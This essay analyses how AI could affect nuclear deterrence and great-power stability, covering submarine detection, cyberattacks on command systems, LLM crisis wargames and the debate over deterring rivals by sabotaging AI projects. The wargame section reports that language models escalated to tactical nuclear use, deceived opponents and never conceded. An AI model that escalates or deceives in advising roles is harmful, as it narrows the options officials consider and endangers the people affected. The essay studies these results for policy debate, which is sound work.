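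Sound weakens as it spreads, which limits what better software can do. Near the source, doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter, so software that can recognize a signal four times weaker doubles a sensor's range. Suppose a hypothetical sensor can now hear a submarine 5 kilometers away and therefore covers about 80 square kilometers. Doubling its range would increase that area to about 310 square kilometers. To watch a patrol area of 5 million square kilometers, a navy would still need about 16,000 sensors, down from 64,000.

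An attacker planning a first strike would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) covered a Chinese study of an AI system with a reported detection rate of 95 percent, and suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare. Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, an attacker would have only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten, assuming the outcomes were independent. A single surviving American submarine can carry about 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

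The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China wants to challenge American undersea power with new sensors and underwater drones but does not yet have the capacity. He called his conclusions tentative because little information is public. Much of his concern was about attack submarines, which help deter a Chinese move against Taiwan, so better detection could matter in a conventional war well before it endangered American missile submarines. China's own missile submarines are more vulnerable to better detection. Western navies generally consider them noisier than American ones, and they have to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Pacific.

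Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which can hide by moving. The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that both countries keep most of these launchers in garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack could destroy them there without needing to track them. AI becomes important once a warning has sent the launchers onto the roads. The essay predicts that satellites and AI image analysis would find most of them even then, although defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

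That expectation may be too high. Radar satellites can see through clouds and darkness, but each one passes over a given road for only a few minutes. Following the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and defenders already have cheap ways to confuse their radar. AI can sort the images faster, but it cannot supply images from times when no satellite was overhead. Still, American intelligence agencies have tracked submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than most people realize, so it would be unwise to treat either as impossible to find.

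James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give an attacker enough confidence to strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, and no government can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. He draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, especially once the defender adds decoys. Defenders can also use AI to design better decoys. If the oceans did become transparent, Fearon notes, missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy can follow them.

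However, countermeasures such as tunnels and new submarines take years, while an attacker may be able to install better image-analysis software within weeks. Fearon accepts that trying to restore a secure second strike could itself be dangerous, since it may involve larger arsenals or riskier ways of controlling them. More accurate weapons could add to the danger. According to the counterforce essay, an attacker with better guidance could use very small warheads, reducing civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That would not make the launchers easier to find, but it might make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

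### Cyberattacks on command systems

A country with intact missiles cannot retaliate if the order to launch never reaches them. An attacker might be able to use models such as Claude Mythos, which find and exploit software flaws, to disable a rival's nuclear command system or feed it false information.

Fearon's main answer is to isolate command systems from outside networks, which nuclear powers largely do already and could do more thoroughly. Isolation can still fail, as it did around 2010 when the Stuxnet program damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges after reaching machines with no internet connection, probably on portable drives. But a successful intrusion would usually cut a command system's communications only temporarily. To remove the threat of retaliation, the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restored communications. A cyberattack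 on command systems therefore has most of the problems of any other first strike.

Submarines and mobile launchers need to receive orders by radio, so some links cannot be isolated. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, which senders and receivers hold in advance. The weaknesses in cryptography that American companies disclosed in December 2026 make printed codes more attractive. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses them twice, no mathematical discovery can break them, though a spy can steal them.

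The best evidence on how people would react comes from a wargame with 580 human players in 115 teams. The researchers varied whether a team's nuclear command system had cyber weaknesses and whether the team could exploit weaknesses in the enemy's system. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although some handed launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. Players who could attack the enemy's systems posed the greater danger, because they grew overconfident and planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

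This result complicates Fearon's more hopeful suggestion that if both sides can penetrate each other's networks, neither will trust its own equipment to work in a complex operation, and both may hesitate to start one. That hesitation depends on leaders thinking about their own weaknesses as much as the enemy's, and many of the players did not.

### Missile defense

A modest missile defense can help the side that attacks first, because the defense then faces only the few enemy warheads that survive the attack. AI could improve such defenses by tracking more objects at once and telling warheads from decoys. Fearon thinks a near-perfect defense is even less likely than a successful first strike.

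Suppose again that 100 warheads survive an attack. A defense that stops 90 percent of them lets ten through. If it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is still only 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, it would need to stop about 999 in every 1,000, and nobody could test the defense under realistic conditions beforehand.

Decoys make this harder. Interceptors against long-range missiles usually strike in space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon and a warhead follow the same path. AI might detect small differences in temperature or motion, but the attacker can remove some of these differences by putting the real warhead inside a balloon too.

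An attacker can also avoid the defense. Fearon lists hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, and nuclear devices that agents smuggle into the enemy's country in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop. Fearon suspects that Russia developed it partly because of worries about American missile defense, which apparently also contributed to the weapons that Putin presented in 2018.

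### Less time to decide

A missile launched from one continent takes about half an hour to reach another, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes. AI can speed up the fighting that comes before a launch, though it cannot make the missile much faster. *Algorithmic Stability*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a concern that fast autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict before leaders have had time to signal their intentions. Officials might also follow recommendations from software whose reasoning they cannot examine. The analysis notes that scholars have barely tested such claims.

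AI could also give leaders more time. If software can check a warning against several sensors in two minutes instead of ten, a president has eight more minutes to think. In the collection that bears her name, Sarah Kreps expects advanced AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between governments. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether officials use the extra time to think or act sooner instead.

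Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The models made these choices at the same time and could lie. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

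At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where Payne puts the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. This fits the worry about time pressure, but the sample is only 12 games, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so differences between scenarios may explain part of the change. A losing model also has nothing more to lose on the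 last turn of a game, whereas a government would have to live with the consequences of escalating.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, also objects to how the game simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with another, which was always more severe, by up to three steps. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Accidents caused two of them, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

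In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country being advised and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each prompt to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but a nuclear attack in fewer than 2 percent.

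The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. The two sides took about 31 actions in total in an average game, so even if each action had only a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half the games would include at least one. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the models in Payne's games faced an opponent that also escalated, under rules that rewarded winning.

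The answers in the larger study were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked one of these models only once would therefore not know whether the answer reflected a consistent tendency or chance. The answers also varied by country. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

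Multiple-choice questions can make models look less cooperative than they are. When the only choices were to cooperate or not, Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70 percent of answers. The researchers then repeated a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, 14 of 24 answers were "None of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperation under conditions, as most real negotiators would.

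Results from other simulations differ on how far escalation goes. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which eight simulated countries had 27 possible actions over a 14-day crisis. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, reports simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and ended in stalemate or bargaining. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a Taiwan war exercise with 15 human participants, followed by AI simulations. Both the RUSI and Heritage publications describe limited nuclear war as a zone of "optimal instability", so they may share a method or an author and should probably not count as independent confirmation.

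None of these results predicts what a government would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that researchers use wargames to study human judgment, and that a game without human players provides data only about the models. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the models learned from books on deterrence that concentrate on threats and resolve, and from official statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private remarks about the limits of such threats rarely reach the training data.

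The results are more useful as a warning about using models for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions on nuclear use, but staff may still ask a model to summarize intelligence or suggest options. If its suggestions change from one run to the next and seldom include a concession, they could narrow the options a tired official considers. Testing this would require experiments in which people make decisions with and without a model's help. Games with human players also have limits, because the players don't fear an attack on their own cities.

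### Fear that a rival's lead will become permanent

A government might also attack because it expects to be helpless later. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes how the United States or China could fear economic, technological and military subjugation if the other seemed close to superintelligence, and notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

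War is destructive, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon identified a commitment problem as one reason they may fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's bargain, but nobody can force it to keep the promise once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause many of these bargaining failures.

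Suppose, to make the condition exact, that a declining state and its rival divide a stake worth 1 in each of three periods. If they fight in the first period, each can expect 0.4 per period, or 1.2 in total, and the fighting destroys the rest. An equal division would give each 1.5, so both would prefer peace if it could last. But both know that the rival will make an AI breakthrough after the first period.

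Suppose the breakthrough will make a later war worthless to the declining state. The rival will then have no reason to leave it anything in the second and third periods. The most the declining state can get from peace is the whole stake in the first period and nothing afterward, or 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. That is less than the 1.2 it can expect from fighting now, so it fights. The rival would gladly promise it more for later, but would have no reason to keep that promise after the breakthrough.

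If the breakthrough cuts the value of a later war only to 0.3 per period, the rival has to keep offering at least 0.3, because the declining state could otherwise fight for it. Peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 to the declining state, so it does not attack. The turning point is 0.1, where the best peaceful offer equals 1.2, the value of attacking now.

A slower decline can prevent war, even if the declining state ends up just as weak as in the first case. Suppose the value of war falls to 0.2 in the second period and to 0 only in the third. By fighting in the second period, the declining state would secure 0.2 for each of the two remaining periods, or 0.4 in total, so the rival has to give it that much to prevent a war. Peace can now be worth up to 1.4 to the declining state, which is enough to keep it from fighting.

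Nuclear weapons change these numbers because an attack on a nuclear power risks the attacker's own cities, so war now may be worth far less than 0.4. At 0.1 per period, or 0.3 in all, war would not be worth fighting even for a state certain to be helpless later, because it could still get 1 from peace. A state that keeps a secure second strike will not become helpless either. Fearon, writing thirty years after his original article, gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side that cares more can bid by accepting more risk, whereas in a conventional war the stronger side can overpower the weaker.

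The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous if leaders believe that AI will take away their ability to retaliate, or if they have an option short of war, such as sabotaging the rival's data centers. In every one of Payne's games about a shift in power, language models argued for acting before it was too late. But their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the games are little evidence that the models would have reached that conclusion on their own.

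### How much the first mover would gain

People who expect a decisive first-mover advantage usually expect it to come from automated AI research. Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's research speeds up, and a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability. In a hypothetical case where the follower is always six months behind, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if its capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

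According to Mueller, advocates think such a lead could bring weapons and cyberattacks that others cannot resist, protection against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and the power to manipulate a rival's political system. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

Fearon and Mueller think the advantage would take longer to arrive. An AI system may design an excellent drone, but a country still needs factories to build it and soldiers who know how to use it, and many people and organizations have to agree on the details. Fearon thinks AI may matter most militarily to whichever country learns to make its defense industry more productive, which is as much a political task as a technical one. Mueller expects AI with broad human-level abilities no earlier than the 2030s and thinks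 countries would need more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. He adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop such a system first, then steal what they can and use it more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory, though Washington's growing control over laboratories could remove that doubt.

Chinese models have so far stayed within months of American ones, which suggests that a follower can catch up quickly. But some of that success may have depended on distillation and rented American chips, and people still did most of the research during this period. The gap could grow if automated research speeds up the leader before the follower, though even then the leader would have to turn better models into weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

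Leaders may have to act before they know which view is right. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before advanced AI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety. The three-period example gives another reason for caution about speed, because a sudden shift leaves less room for a peaceful bargain. Kreps' proposal would help only if the openness convinced governments that the coming shift was small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, divides the race into four phases: neither country has advanced AI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. CNAS (2026) warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can clearly observe when the technology arrives.

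RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the choice facing Washington and Beijing to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The comparison depends on how much a country loses by coming second. If it loses almost everything, slowing down is too risky. But if it can catch up within months, it may gain more by going slowly and avoiding accidents, in which case the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

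*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers some evidence for Mueller's point that beliefs about a technology matter in their own right. It reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of advanced AI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined the technology. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out in time only by bypassing its usual procedures.

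## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI lead but wants to avoid a war could threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects. This threat is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could retaliate even after a nuclear first strike. Under MAIM, each country expects its rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so it has little reason to start one.

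### The premises, the ladder and the rules

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power would stand by while a rival became the only country with superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, it could develop weapons that no other country could counter, perhaps including a way around nuclear deterrence, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They also think major powers could intervene, because frontier AI depends on very large data centers that a foreign state can find and disrupt. Since governments have both the motive and the means, they argue, MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, even though neither has announced it.

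They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted that one country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind and could probably steal the best American models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that fully automated research could turn a short lead into a very long one.

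The paper arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government starts low to give its rival a chance to back down, and because it cannot know beforehand how much pressure will be enough. Sabotage of the project is deterrence by denial, and the wider hostilities are deterrence by punishment.

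Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several steps to keep this arrangement stable. Rival governments should agree on the ladder in advance and tell each other which kinds of project would provoke them. Companies should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Governments should accept inspections, which could show that a data center was only serving ordinary customers. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so well that rivals could no longer sabotage them. This last recommendation follows the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, which deliberately kept both sides vulnerable. It is in tension with the paper's aim of keeping powerful AI away from terrorists, because security against theft also hinders sabotage by rival states.

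### Seeing the red line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It has no objection to force as such. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data center that violated an international moratorium. Its doubt is whether MAIM would work, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

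1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It has a credible ability to carry out its threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI considers the first three conditions the weakest point of MAIM. Hendrycks has suggested, as an example of a red line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. MIRI objects that this comes very late, because there may be little time between AI systems that write software for their developers, which everyone accepts, and AI systems that produce a decisive weapon. Ordinary progress would cross an earlier line, because a model that programs better is usually also better at AI research. Developers cannot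 predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often find ways to get better performance from it after training. A country can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing.

Foreign observers know less about an AI project than its developers do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes four difficulties in monitoring a rival's progress. Satellites and trade records reveal chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, and it is harder to track because many companies at many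 sites contribute to it. Finally, a government that spies on a project to judge the danger may also use what it learns to catch up, which gives the other side reason to hide everything.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that put China ahead. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose intelligence officers make 1,000 assessments of foreign computing projects, 20 of which concern a dangerous project. If they recognize 90 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flag only 5 percent of the harmless ones, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so almost three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

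In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the phrase in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. AI Frontiers describes how leaders may decide to attack first if they think a rival will attack because their own side looks close to superintelligence.

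Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government that has promised to respond to certain projects, and prepared the means, may find it harder to ignore an uncertain warning than one that has made no such promise.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected the threat of sabotage to improve visibility, since a state that can credibly threaten it can demand inspections in return for holding back. MIRI points out that this is circular. To threaten a response when a rival crosses a line, a government must be able to detect the crossing, which requires the inspections that the threat is supposed to win. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as data centers that are probably harmless or targets unrelated to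 AI. MIRI calls such coercion unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja see a gradual solution. States would use espionage to support their first threats, gain some transparency through those threats, and then use that transparency to make more precise threats. This could work if the initial espionage is good enough. In 2025 they could reasonably argue that it was, because they found security at most laboratories remarkably lax. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened security around their most capable models to protect their discoveries in cryptography, so foreign spies may learn less while the stakes are rising.

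They also dispute the need for a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" influence behavior even though the word is vague. If words fail, the rival learns from the first small act of sabotage that it has gone too far. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example: Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful because some response is possible.

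These examples show that a threat can work without a precise limit on severity. But each involves a recognizable event, such as a power outage or an aircraft crossing a border, and only its seriousness is in question. A foreign government might not notice that a laboratory had automated the last part of its research, and the laboratory itself might not be able to say which day that happened.

### Whether sabotage would work

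MIRI's fourth and fifth conditions concern the credibility of the threat. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without ending them, because developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of a damaged model. It notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

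Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development is much more vulnerable than this suggests. It requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. The chips come from fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

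The number of targets depends partly on the stage of the project. Training a frontier model takes many chips working together, so few sites are suitable. Fully automated research would rely on copies of a finished model, and the developer could copy that model's weights to any site with enough chips. Research experiments would still need a lot of compute, so attacks could slow them down. But by the time a project reaches the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja favor, it may already be harder to stop than it was during training.

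An attacker also has to fear the response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could reinforce that fear by promising massive retaliation and hardening its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney consider this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

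Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody would know who carried it out, because the rival is discouraged by the expected failure of its project. That is correct about the rival, but the saboteur still has to worry about retaliation. Covert operations reduce this risk but are the most likely to cause only a delay. A physical attack on data centers could do more damage, but the victim would probably know who was responsible.

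Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Sabotage and, in June 2025, American bombing set back the Iranian program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that states will attack a technology they fear than that they will do so against an equal.

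Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack, which gives its rivals a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption and nuclear deterrence on retaliation, but say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. Frelinger and Mueller prefer making AI projects resilient enough to withstand an attack (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

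Critics and defenders also disagree about who would be the aggressor. The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to gain total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Most governments now treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

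### The rival's calculation

The last two conditions depend on how a rival weighs the risk of sabotage against the gain from success. In a simple model, let d be the chance that the deterring state detects a project in time, and s the chance that its sabotage then stops the project. Let G be the rival's gain if the project succeeds and L its loss if sabotage stops it, both compared with not racing. The expected value of racing is (1 − d × s) × G − d × s × L. The threat deters the rival only if this value is negative, which requires d × s to exceed G/(G + L).

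With G = 10 and L = 2, the threshold for d × s is 10/12, or about 0.83. Suppose the deterring state has a 90 percent chance of detecting the project and a 50 percent chance of stopping it once detected. Then d × s is 0.45, well below the threshold, and racing is still worth 4.6 on average. Better intelligence alone would not deter racing, since even certain detection would raise d × s only to 0.5. With a 90 percent chance of detection, sabotage would have to succeed about 93 percent of the time to reach the threshold.

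A government that cannot make its sabotage more reliable could try to increase L, the rival's loss if sabotage succeeds. At a probability of 0.45, L would have to exceed about 12, six times its original value, to make racing a losing choice. Losing one AI project would hardly be that damaging, so the government would have to threaten other things the rival values. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from denial toward punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

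Rehman and colleagues argue that deterrence is even harder because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed. In the formula, this puts L close to zero and the threshold close to 1. The state might as well try, because the worst likely result is about what it would get by obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree that the losses are equal, because a state that races despite the threat has to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacks it.

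The formula so far applies only if a state that holds back is safe. If the state expects its rival to carry on, holding back also brings an expected loss, C, and the threshold becomes (G + C)/(G + L). If C is 2, the same as L, the threshold is 1 and no uncertain threat can deter. Each government therefore has to believe that the other will also hold back, which again depends on how well it can see what the other is doing.

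*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare this situation with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike has probability π of succeeding and winning a prize V. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage D in retaliation. The attacker incurs a fixed cost I either way, so attacking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. A more secure enemy second strike lowers π and raises the prize needed to justify an attack. With invented values of I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten.

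The race to advanced AI in the same model has no second strike. An uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, whoever built it, and one state's restraint is assumed to leave the total risk unchanged. A state therefore expects the same damage whether it races or waits, so even a severe disaster gives it no reason to wait. If its rival would also slow down, restraint would reduce the risk, and the expected damage would give the state a reason to wait. MAIM is one way of trying to force both sides to slow down together.

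A government's fear of its own project can also make it easier to deter. Suppose it believes that a successful race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster, with a loss of 35, and otherwise brings the full gain of 10. The expected gain falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 35 = 1, and the threshold to 0.33. The sabotage that failed to deter at 0.45 would now be enough. MAIM should therefore work better the more seriously governments take the loss of control.

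MIRI's seventh condition is that leaders weigh these considerations at all. Leaders usually dislike large risks, which favors deterrence. But the prospect of permanent defeat could make them more willing to gamble, and governments that leave development to private companies may let those companies race for fear of interfering with a possible victory. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would help even if a rival raced anyway, because the cost of protecting its project would slow the rival down and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions while others still had time to respond.

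Delaney estimates the likelihood of each step in this sequence for the case in which China threatens an American lead. The first estimate is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down and avoid a world war. The combined probability is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgment, but they suggest that even a sympathetic reader can be far from accepting that MAIM is already the default. MIRI asks why governments have so far done little beyond export controls to stop each other's progress if the incentives are so strong. Mazarr answers that American leaders believe they can stay ahead, while most Chinese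 experts see a gradual competition in which wide use matters as much as the best model.

### Automated AI research in late 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja's red line requires a rival to distinguish AI systems that do all the research from those that help people do it. In 2025, systems that do all the research were still a forecast. By late 2026, AI companies had moved close enough to building them to provide some evidence of how visible the change would be.

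*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week examination of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, between August and October 2026. METR staff reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the test results, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

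A foreign government would have seen much less. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models make the acceleration clear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz adds that the redactions included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which a worried rival would want to see. AI Frontiers had predicted that evidence of how dangerous a project is can also help a competitor copy it.

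Even Anthropic had trouble judging how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its safety policy contains a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. In August it told the public that the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a true figure that could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

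Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, in a judgment quoted by Mowshowitz. A company can reasonably adopt extra safeguards on such uncertain evidence, since it loses little if the evidence turns out to be wrong. But a government that used the same evidence to justify sabotage would be attacking another nuclear power over a threshold that the developer itself could not locate.

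The change is also coming in stages at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers already use coding agents, often several at a time, to write code, run experiments and handle more complex tasks.

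An AI intern that needs human direction falls well short of fully automated research. But the progression suggests that a company could reach full automation one kind of task at a time, with people still doing some of the work until late in the process. An outsider would have to decide which tasks to count and whether the line lay at 80, 95 or 100 percent of them. Even then, the percentage would be a poor guide to the speed of research, because a laboratory that has automated 95 percent of its research may still have to wait for people to do the rest.

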